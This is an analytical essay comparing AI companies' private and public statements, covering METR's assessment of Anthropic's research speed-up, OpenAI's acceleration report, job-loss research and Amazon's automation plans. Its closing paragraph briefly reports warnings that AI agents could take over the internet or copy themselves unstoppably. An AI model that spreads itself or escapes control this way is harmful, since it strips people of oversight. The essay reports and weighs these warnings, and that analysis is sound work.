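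His public remarks about flu are a closer match. On 9 March he tweeted that 37,000 Americans had died of flu the year before without anything shutting down, and contrasted this with 546 confirmed coronavirus cases. He was encouraging people to think flu was worse, a month after telling Woodward the opposite. On 19 March he told Woodward the virus was affecting "plenty of young people", but five days later he implied in public that only older people needed protection.

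Trump also told Woodward on 19 March that "I wanted to always play it down" because he didn't want to create a panic. This is unusually good evidence because he contradicted himself on the same question within weeks and gave his reason on tape. He may not have been protecting only the public, though. Greenberg (2020), in *McEnany says Trump never downplayed the virus*, recalls a February tweet in which Trump called the virus "very much under control" and said the stock market was starting to look very good to him.

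Greenberg also records that on 17 March Trump publicly claimed to have felt that Covid-19 was a pandemic long before anyone called it one. Leaders can easily claim foresight afterwards, so if a technology executive says in 2030 that he always knew AGI was close, his claim will prove nothing without a record from the time.

The first recorded remarks took seven months to reach the public. According to ABC News, Woodward said he had needed time to confirm that Trump's private comments were accurate, and Trump replied that Woodward should have gone public at once if he thought they were so bad. DW's *Trump on COVID-19* (2020) notes that Woodward drew criticism for waiting. A reporter who has a private remark on tape still has to check whether it is true, which can delay publication.

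The gap between Trump's private and public statements was also his own rather than the whole government's. On 5 February, two days before he first spoke to Woodward about the virus, an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told reporters that the agency was preparing as if for a pandemic, according to WHYY's *As Trump played down coronavirus, health experts' alarm grew* (2020). On 25 February she said the question was when, not if, the virus would spread in the United States. Americans could hear the warning from health officials, though Trump had a much larger audience.

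### Where the comparison with AI fails

ExxonMobil played down a danger in its advertising, whereas several AI companies publicly predict enormous change. Repeating the 2017 study with AI companies might show that their advertisements predicted more change than their internal papers, which would support the exaggeration view. The concealment view would need internal papers that predicted even more change than the public forecasts.

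Supran and Oreskes could also use the IPCC's conclusions to decide when doubt stopped being reasonable. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about when AGI will arrive, so a company that publicly expresses doubt may be stating a reasonable view. Evidence that its leaders privately disagree with that view can come only from their own words.

Later temperature measurements showed how accurate ExxonMobil's warming forecasts were, but nobody can check an AGI forecast yet. Researchers could test a company's short-term forecasts sooner, such as an internal prediction made in January of its next model's score on a particular exam in June. A good record on such predictions would make the company's longer-term forecasts more credible, but would not show that they were right.

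AI forecasts also change faster than climate forecasts. Kokotajlo changed his mind twice in about 20 months, so an internal estimate from 2025 is weak evidence of whether a speech in 2026 was sincere. The Trump recordings are closer in time to his public statements, but he was describing a disease that was already killing people in China, whereas an executive's forecast of superintelligence is about something nobody has built. Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report avoids several of these problems because the company answered the same question about its current research speed in both.

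## Unreleased models and private estimates of research speed

METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic had let METR's staff inside the company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of the company's research speed in October and a separate review of what Anthropic had written on the subject in August.

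### What METR could see

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the access Anthropic gave it. Anthropic supplied internal test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training methods had become, headcounts, staff surveys, and figures for computing power and spending on AI agents. It also supplied forecasts of how a future model would score. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff on agreed subjects, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to hand over information in a few cases.

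METR worked entirely from records and conversations. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out, so it could not test for itself whether they were as good as Anthropic's scores implied.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several facts that bear on METR's independence. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

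Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Anthropic published its own figure in September. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one sample week in July went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Outsiders could have learned from the cancelled check whether that week was typical.

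### Twice as fast as before

A single test is a poor measure of several years of progress, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this by combining many tests into one scale. Models that have taken some of the same tests link the easy tests to the hard ones, so the scores of a 2024 model and a 2026 model can be compared even if the two took none of the same tests. Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, which includes models it has not released.

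METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At the faster rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in 12 months as it used to make in almost 23.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed and got estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

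The assumption matters because a test score doesn't show how much harder the additional problems a new model solves are. Suppose one model solves 60 problems out of 100 and its successor solves 80. The successor is only slightly better if the extra 20 problems were barely harder than the first 60, but much better if they were far harder, in which case the line on the graph should be steeper. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly sped up.

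When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR also listed reasons why the index could mislead in either direction. It consists of tasks whose answers a computer or an expert can check, and progress may be faster on those than on vaguer work. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently increased again, and the index had at times risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

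METR's overall conclusion was therefore a judgement by its staff. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They had initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because each advance tends to be harder than the last and progress has depended on ever more computing power. Their change of mind deserves some weight, since people more easily find results they expect, and they had not expected this one. But they changed their minds partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

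### How much of the speed comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, perhaps 80%, though this was a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

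People were still doing most of the research, with AI's help. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their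 answers and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same factor.

Even if the employees were right about their own speedup, a twelvefold gain could fit METR's estimate. Suppose AI speeds up tasks that used to take 55% of a project's time, but not the other 45%, such as waiting for a training run to finish. With a twelvefold gain on those tasks, the project takes 45% + 55%/12, or about 50%, of its former time, so it runs twice as fast. With a sixfold gain, it takes 45% + 55%/6, or about 54%. The gain reported in polls could therefore double while the project finished only slightly sooner. Even a startling leaked poll, in which staff claimed to be 12 times faster, would be weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

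### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August, covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but was less confident in that rating than before, partly because its best tests were no longer hard enough for its models.

In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors the same day that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

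Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

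This is a private-public gap in the strict sense, though it concerns certainty more than direction, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two in both versions. But "not yet by a factor of 2" would be true whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. A reader who guessed 1.5 would have thought Anthropic was making 18 months of progress a year, when the indicator implied almost 24. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

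METR objected to the impression the public wording left, but the wording may still have been literally true. Anthropic was describing only the speed-up caused by AI, whereas METR's figure of two for October covers every cause. If Anthropic's pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. The speed-up over having no AI at all would be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the earlier period.

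The difference between "below two" and "about two" also mattered under Anthropic's own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that would rather not announce crossing a threshold has a reason to prefer the lower description.

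### Did Anthropic mean to understate it?

Trade secrecy is a poor explanation for this omission. A rival could learn nothing about training a model from the statement that a doubling was plausible, and Anthropic let METR publish that statement in November.

The equivalent section of Anthropic's February report also gave the public a somewhat more reassuring account of automated research than the company's evidence supported. When METR reviewed it, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. This was more likely careless than deliberate. METR also said Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

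Much of Anthropic's other behaviour is hard to explain if it wanted to hide the acceleration. It gave METR the private report and let METR tell the public that the public version was an understatement. On 12 September, less than a month after the report, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Five days later the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic also published estimates of the acceleration with two later models, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

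Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to exaggerate its progress to attract investors. Yet its public statement was more modest than its private one. That is evidence against exaggeration in this case, though a company that understates one thing can still exaggerate another.

Most likely, somebody at Anthropic chose a sentence for the public version that was firmer and more reassuring than the evidence justified. Only the drafts, or the people who wrote them, could show whether that person wanted to avoid the threshold, wanted to avoid alarm, or summarised carelessly. The gap between the sentence and the evidence was real but small, and Anthropic helped to expose it within three months.

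### What the redactions cost

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed information, which included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

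METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another expert who saw the evidence might therefore reach a different conclusion, and the public cannot find out whether one would.

METR had reported earlier in the year, in its study of rogue AI agents at four companies, that no redactions mattered to its conclusions, apart from any it noted. Companies seem more willing to let outsiders discuss how their models might misbehave than why their research is getting faster.

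In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended the redactions partly on safety grounds, arguing that helping other companies go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing it.

His argument is strong for training methods but weaker for forecasts, because a rival who saw Anthropic's prediction for its next model would learn how fast the company expected to move but not how to match that pace. The prediction might still frighten the rival into racing harder.

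The forecasts are also the material closest to what AI companies are alleged to conceal. METR's account of its access shows that Anthropic makes private written predictions about models it has not finished. It is not known whether these predict faster progress than the company's public forecasts do. They concern a future model's test scores and may contain no date for AGI.

The details of the bottlenecks matter because they affect whether a company that works twice as fast today will keep accelerating. That depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each new generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the following generation takes 1.2 times as much work. The time per generation is then multiplied by 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. If the first generation takes six months, the next takes 4.8, then 3.8, and so on. In this simple model, the total never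 exceeds 6/(1 − 0.8), or 30 months, however many generations there are. Something, such as a shortage of chips, would eventually break the pattern, but progress could become extremely fast first.

If each generation instead takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, the multiplier becomes 1.8/1.5, or 1.2, and the generations take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months. AI still speeds up the researchers, but progress slows. A reader who knows only that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

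METR saw no evidence that training methods, data or computing power would be significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, and it concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its view. Mowshowitz wrote that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away. Readers can't test that claim without the pages that Anthropic removed.

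McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would share its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its responsible scaling policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already judged, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A useful reply would give Anthropic's best estimate and range for the speed-up and its view on whether it has crossed that threshold, none of which would reveal how it trains its models.

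### How far behind the public was

The documents published in August and November let readers estimate how long some of Anthropic's unreleased models existed before outsiders could read about them. The Indian Express reports the months when Anthropic finished training three of these models.

| Model | Training finished | Described publicly | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July 2026 | 14 August | About 2 to 6 weeks |
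| Model 3 | August–September 2026 | 5 November | About 5 to 14 weeks |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 | 5 November | Up to about 9 weeks |

Staff may have started using a model some time after its training ended, so the period of unannounced use was probably shorter in some cases. METR found it more useful to date each model from the day most employees could use it.

These delays are mostly shorter than Kokotajlo's guess that companies hold a frontier capability for three to nine months before announcing it. But he was writing about capabilities, and the public can't try these models and has learned little about what they can do, beyond their existence and their effect on a graph. By 5 November, Model 2 had existed for at least 14 weeks without a release. METR also listed an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, so keeping a model back isn't new for the company.

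Risk reports published every six months are better suited to a technology that changes more slowly than AI. The August report described models as of 15 July. By the time METR published its assessment 16 weeks later, Anthropic had finished two more models. If Anthropic was working at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in more than seven months.

The index gives a rough measure of what outsiders missed. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of about 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 because it included newer unreleased models. The difference is well within METR's margin of error, but Mowshowitz argues that the newer models make it less plausible that Anthropic made one sudden jump with its Mythos models and then returned to its old speed. Someone who looked only at public models could take that reassuring view, but the unreleased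 models continued the steeper line.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, who could see such models when the public couldn't, have told reporters that the models worry them. A delay of a few weeks could just be the time Anthropic needed to test the model before describing it, so the delay alone doesn't show that the company kept quiet for gain.

### OpenAI reports a smaller change

On 18 November, two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), its own account of AI's role in its research. OpenAI reported that its agents could complete an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

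OpenAI's figure for the overall pace of progress was much less dramatic. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is about 1.17 times Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024, compared with METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic.

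The two ratios measure different things. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas OpenAI's 1.17 is relative to an estimate for the whole frontier over an overlapping period. OpenAI's figure is also an average since August 2025, so a burst of progress in the past few months would barely change it. METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, lies between the two. Anthropic's ratio may be higher because the company had been slow and was catching up, a possibility METR acknowledged. Still, the OpenAI figure makes it harder to argue that every leading company privately knows its progress has doubled.

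Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October the median was $2,400 a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using $23,000 worth. Progress did not speed up nearly as much as this fourfold rise in use, partly because agents were much better at some jobs than others. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, but only 25% of attempts to write the software that runs finished models for users.

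Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to choose easier ones, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more research activity doesn't show that science is progressing faster. OpenAI also did its own assessment, whereas Anthropic was assessed by METR.

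OpenAI also asked its researchers where the ideas for its latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the central ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with important insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

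In a survey of 28 OpenAI researchers, 27 preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. This measures how useful they find the model and doesn't show how fast OpenAI's research is progressing. In a separate survey of 101 people, the company's median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents for three months.

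OpenAI's leaders had publicly predicted a larger acceleration well before this. When the company released GPT-5.5 in April, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and that they should expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). So far OpenAI's index shows a modest increase over Epoch's figure, though seven months may be too short to test a medium-term forecast.

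In the November report, OpenAI also published remarks from several researchers who said they were still better than its agents at deciding which ideas were worth pursuing. One of them had no confidence that this advantage would last long.

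## Unpublished findings and plans on job losses

OpenAI published its researchers' doubts about its agents. Eleven months earlier, people who knew its economics team had accused the company of being much less open about job losses.

### OpenAI's economics team

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on AI's harm to the economy, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Four unnamed sources told the magazine that at least two members of the economics team had quit in frustration, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) says his internal farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto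 advocacy arm".

The accusation became stronger as it was repeated. eWeek described a team pulled between two roles. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* said the team was "pretty much functioning" as an advocacy arm, and Landymore changed that to a "propaganda arm".

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in a Slack message that WIRED saw. He wrote that his view on hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". But he said people expect OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. According to Landymore, Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research.

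A rule like that could hold back bad news without banning it. The team reported that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, which doesn't call for a solution. A finding that AI will put paralegals out of work would call for one, and might go unpublished until somebody thinks of it.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for political damage control. This arrangement makes the research team look less independent, but it doesn't show that Lehane ever stopped a paper.

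Nobody has shown that OpenAI suppressed a specific finding. None of these three accounts of WIRED's story identifies a study, figure or forecast that the company blocked. Managers may have rejected finished papers, in which case there would be hidden findings that someone could leak. But researchers may instead have avoided topics they expected managers to dislike, or the company may have published everything and promoted only the encouraging results, and then there would be nothing hidden to leak.

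Miles Brundage had made a milder complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He led its AGI Readiness team, which had until recently included the economists. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that outsiders now examined OpenAI's output so closely that he found it hard "to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but they had "become too much" for him. Altman was among those who commented on drafts of the post, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024).

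Brundage published the post while still an employee, two days before he left. In it, he wrote that he worried a lot about AI disrupting opportunities for people who desperately want work. He also thought that within years, "not decades", AI could create enough wealth for people to retire early and live well, if governments shared it fairly. He was publicly stating much the same expectation that insiders supposedly hide, even as he complained about limits on publishing. He also said there was no large gap in 2024 between what the labs had and what the public could use, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun keeping much stronger models to themselves.

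### Amazon's plans for hiring

Documents from inside Amazon contain the figures and dates that the OpenAI dispute lacks. The New York Times described them in October 2025, and its reporter, Karen Weise, discussed them on the radio in WFAE's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025). The robotics team's main expectations were:

- by 2027, robots would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States, saving about 30 cents on each item it handles
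- from 2025 to 2027, automation would save $12.6 billion
- by 2033, Amazon would avoid more than 600,000 hires while selling about twice as many products
- in the long term, it would automate 75% of its operations

Nusca (2025), in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*, gives the figures for 2027, and TechSpot gives the total savings.

Fortune (2025) pointed out that an avoided hire is not a layoff. Suppose a company with 100 warehouse workers expects its sales to double. At its present productivity it would need 200 workers. If robots let it manage with 140, it avoids 60 hires and still employs 40 more people than before. GeekWire quotes the robotics team as saying that automation would "flatten Amazon's hiring curve". A week after the Times story, Sanders (2025), the Vermont senator, wrote to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, about the hundreds of thousands of "workers you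 will be replacing". But most of the people affected would be people Amazon never hired, and few of them would know they had missed out on a job.

According to the documents, staff also considered saying "advanced technology" instead of "automation" or "AI", and "cobot", short for collaborative robot, instead of "robot". They discussed taking part in community projects because they expected a backlash. Fox and Shorey (2025), in *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, argue that such language presents the replacement of workers as collaboration. They write that Amazon "deliberately sought to avoid" the plainer words, whereas TechSpot and Blaze News describe only a discussion about avoiding them.

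Amazon denied telling executives to avoid any terms. It told Blaze News that leaked documents often give "an incomplete and misleading picture", that thousands of documents of varying accuracy circulate inside the company, and that these seemed to reflect one team's perspective and not its overall hiring strategy. That is a fair objection to the hiring figures, since a robotics team has a reason to promise large savings, but it is less convincing about the robots themselves, because they are that team's job.

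Amazon's public statements were softer than the documents but did not contradict them. Its chief roboticist, Tye Brady, had said earlier in 2025 that robots would replace longstanding tasks rather than long-serving workers. That could be true, since Amazon could avoid 600,000 hires without dismissing anyone, but few listeners would have guessed the number. Amazon has been more direct about corporate jobs. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* quotes its chief executive, Andy Jassy, writing that AI will "reduce our total corporate workforce", and reports that the company has cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025.

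Investors who read Morgan Stanley's research already had a rough idea of the savings. Sanders cites the bank's estimate that warehouse robots would save Amazon $2 billion to $4 billion a year from 2027. Amazon's internal figure works out to $4.2 billion a year and starts two years earlier, though the two estimates may not count the same things.

The documents are evidence of what one team at one company expected from robots, and of the wording its staff thought people might receive better. They aren't evidence about AGI, because a machine can pick goods off a shelf without being able to do nearly all the cognitive work a person can, and an executive who thought AGI was fifty years away could have approved the same plan to save 30 cents an item. They do make it easier to believe that a company expecting anger over automation would soften its language, though the incentives to reassure workers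 already suggest that.

### The warnings and data in the open

Five months before the Amazon story, Amodei publicly predicted something much worse, with heavy losses among entry-level office jobs and unemployment of 10% to 20% within five years. He also accused companies and government of playing it down.

WIRED's sources described something similar at OpenAI, but their complaint was about which research the company chose to publish, and they did not claim to know its leaders' private forecasts. Amodei's critics accuse him of the opposite fault. eWeek reports that David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, said Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that suited it.

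Anthropic also publishes data on the tasks people give to Claude in the Anthropic Economic Index. Outsiders can use it to see where AI is entering office work, but not to confirm Amodei's forecast, because a record of Claude drafting contracts for a law firm doesn't show whether the firm then hired fewer junior lawyers.

In April 2026, OpenAI published its own study of jobs, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026). It sorted more than 900 occupations, covering almost all US employment, by whether AI could do much of the work, whether the job would still need a person, and whether lower prices would create enough extra demand to keep people employed.

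How much demand rises when prices fall can determine whether an occupation gains or loses workers. Suppose AI reduces both the labour needed for a service and its price by 10%. If demand rises by only 4%, the service needs about 94% of its former workers (0.9 × 1.04). If demand rises by 15%, it needs about 104% (0.9 × 1.15). By Richmond's estimates, teachers are near the first case, and software developers are among the occupations where demand responds most.

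| Richmond's category | Share of US jobs |
|---|---:|
| Higher risk of automation in the short term | 18% |
| Employment may fall, but the job still needs people | 24% |
| Employment could grow because of AI | 12% |
| Less change in the short term | 46% |

Richmond used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI product, to judge both the need for people and the response of demand in estimating how OpenAI's products would affect employment. The study describes the demand estimates as rough but largely consistent with published ones where they can be compared.

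Morningstar presented the study as evidence against gloomier forecasts, since "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk. Employment may also fall in the next category, though, and the two categories together make up 42% of jobs, or more than 60 million. A company determined to hide bad news about work would be unlikely to publish that table. But Richmond says the categories "are not job-loss forecasts", and the shares imply no particular unemployment rate in any year. The study therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's leaders privately expect 5% unemployment or 20%.

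In June 2026 OpenAI announced the Economic Research Exchange, which Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* describes as a programme to fund independent research on AI and the economy. AI companies have also been hiring prominent economists. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, said he hoped the companies didn't want economists only to promote their views or "amplify the hype", according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026).

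### What has happened to jobs so far

Mass unemployment had not occurred by mid-2026. Exame reported in June that average unemployment across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was practically the same as when ChatGPT launched in late 2022. In April, Morningstar described a US job market with little hiring and little firing.

A secret forecast of mass unemployment by mid-2026 would therefore have been wrong. Amodei's public forecast could still come true, because its five years run until May 2030. But US unemployment was a little over 4% when he made the forecast, and that rate would have to more than double to reach even the bottom of his range.

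If companies stop recruiting graduates but keep their existing staff, layoffs stay low. The average unemployment rate can also miss much of the effect, because some graduates will take worse jobs or go back to university, and neither group counts as unemployed. Gizmodo wrote in December 2025 that early research already showed AI "crushing the early career job market", and that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called AI "probably a factor" in unemployment. An insider who privately expected young people to struggle to find their first office job would have been more accurate than one who expected mass layoffs.

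Most leading economists have not endorsed anything like Amodei's forecast. Exame cites a University of Chicago survey in which only 11% agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next decade, though some of the rest may have been unsure. Economists may also be too cautious about AI. In another survey, respondents forecast US growth in 2050 assuming very rapid AI progress by 2030. The median academic economist expected about 4%, while AI researchers expected 5.3%.

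Amazon forecast that robots would let it avoid 160,000 hires by 2027. Even in 2027, outsiders will struggle to check this, because they would need to know how many people Amazon would have hired without the robots, and only Amazon is well placed to estimate that.

### Making employers report

Two weeks after the Times described Amazon's documents, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) says the reports would also cover new hires.

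According to ESG Dive, Hawley's announcement cited a projection that AI could drive unemployment up "by as much as 20%" in five years. The figure resembles Amodei's, but a rise *by* 20% is much smaller than a rise *to* 20%. If unemployment starts at 5%, the first takes it to 6%, which is an ordinary downturn, while the second would be a catastrophe.

Employers would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system, loses customers in the same year and dismisses 1,000 claims staff. It could blame AI for all 1,000 layoffs to impress investors, or blame the lost customers to avoid scrutiny from Sanders. A count of layoffs would also miss a plan like Amazon's to save money by hiring fewer people than it otherwise would.

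Reports of this kind would describe only what employers had already done. The public could use them to check last year's reassurances against the layoffs that followed, but an executive who expected to need half as many staff by 2030 would not have to disclose it.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced, according to U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no later action. The bill is one of six on AI and work that GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted in the year to March 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

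## Leaks, court records and the rules on speaking out

Even if that bill passed, executives' expectations would stay private unless somebody leaked them or a court demanded to see them. Both happened in 2026. Axios published two reports based on unnamed insiders, and a lawsuit exposed thousands of pages of OpenAI's internal documents.

### October: planning for a revolt

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working out what to do if an AI disaster turned the public and politicians against them. They had in mind a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cut people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water. They assumed Democrats would do well in the November elections and move fast to shut AI down. They thought no regulation could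 pass before a disaster, but they wanted to shape the laws politicians would turn to after one, so they were concentrating on educating members of Congress.

Curi did not name her industry sources or say how many there were. OpenAI replied that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. It did not confirm or deny that any of the scenarios involved a public revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

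Planning for a disaster is weak evidence of expecting one. Suppose an exercise costs a company $100,000 in staff time and would save it $50 million if the disaster happened. The exercise is worth holding if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, so someone who learns only that it took place can't tell whether the executives put the chance at 1% or 90%. Critics of the industry want plans too. An opinion piece in The Progressive (2026) called in April for legislation that Congress could pass as soon as an AI catastrophe made it politically possible.

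Many insiders also told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. But the companies' leaders had already said similar things in public. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security firm Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". The Czech public broadcaster's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti* adds that Altman had recently told Politico the world should accept that some bad things will happen. Three days after Curi's report, Anthropic published an article warning that AI systems might be only months from copying themselves unstoppably across the internet.

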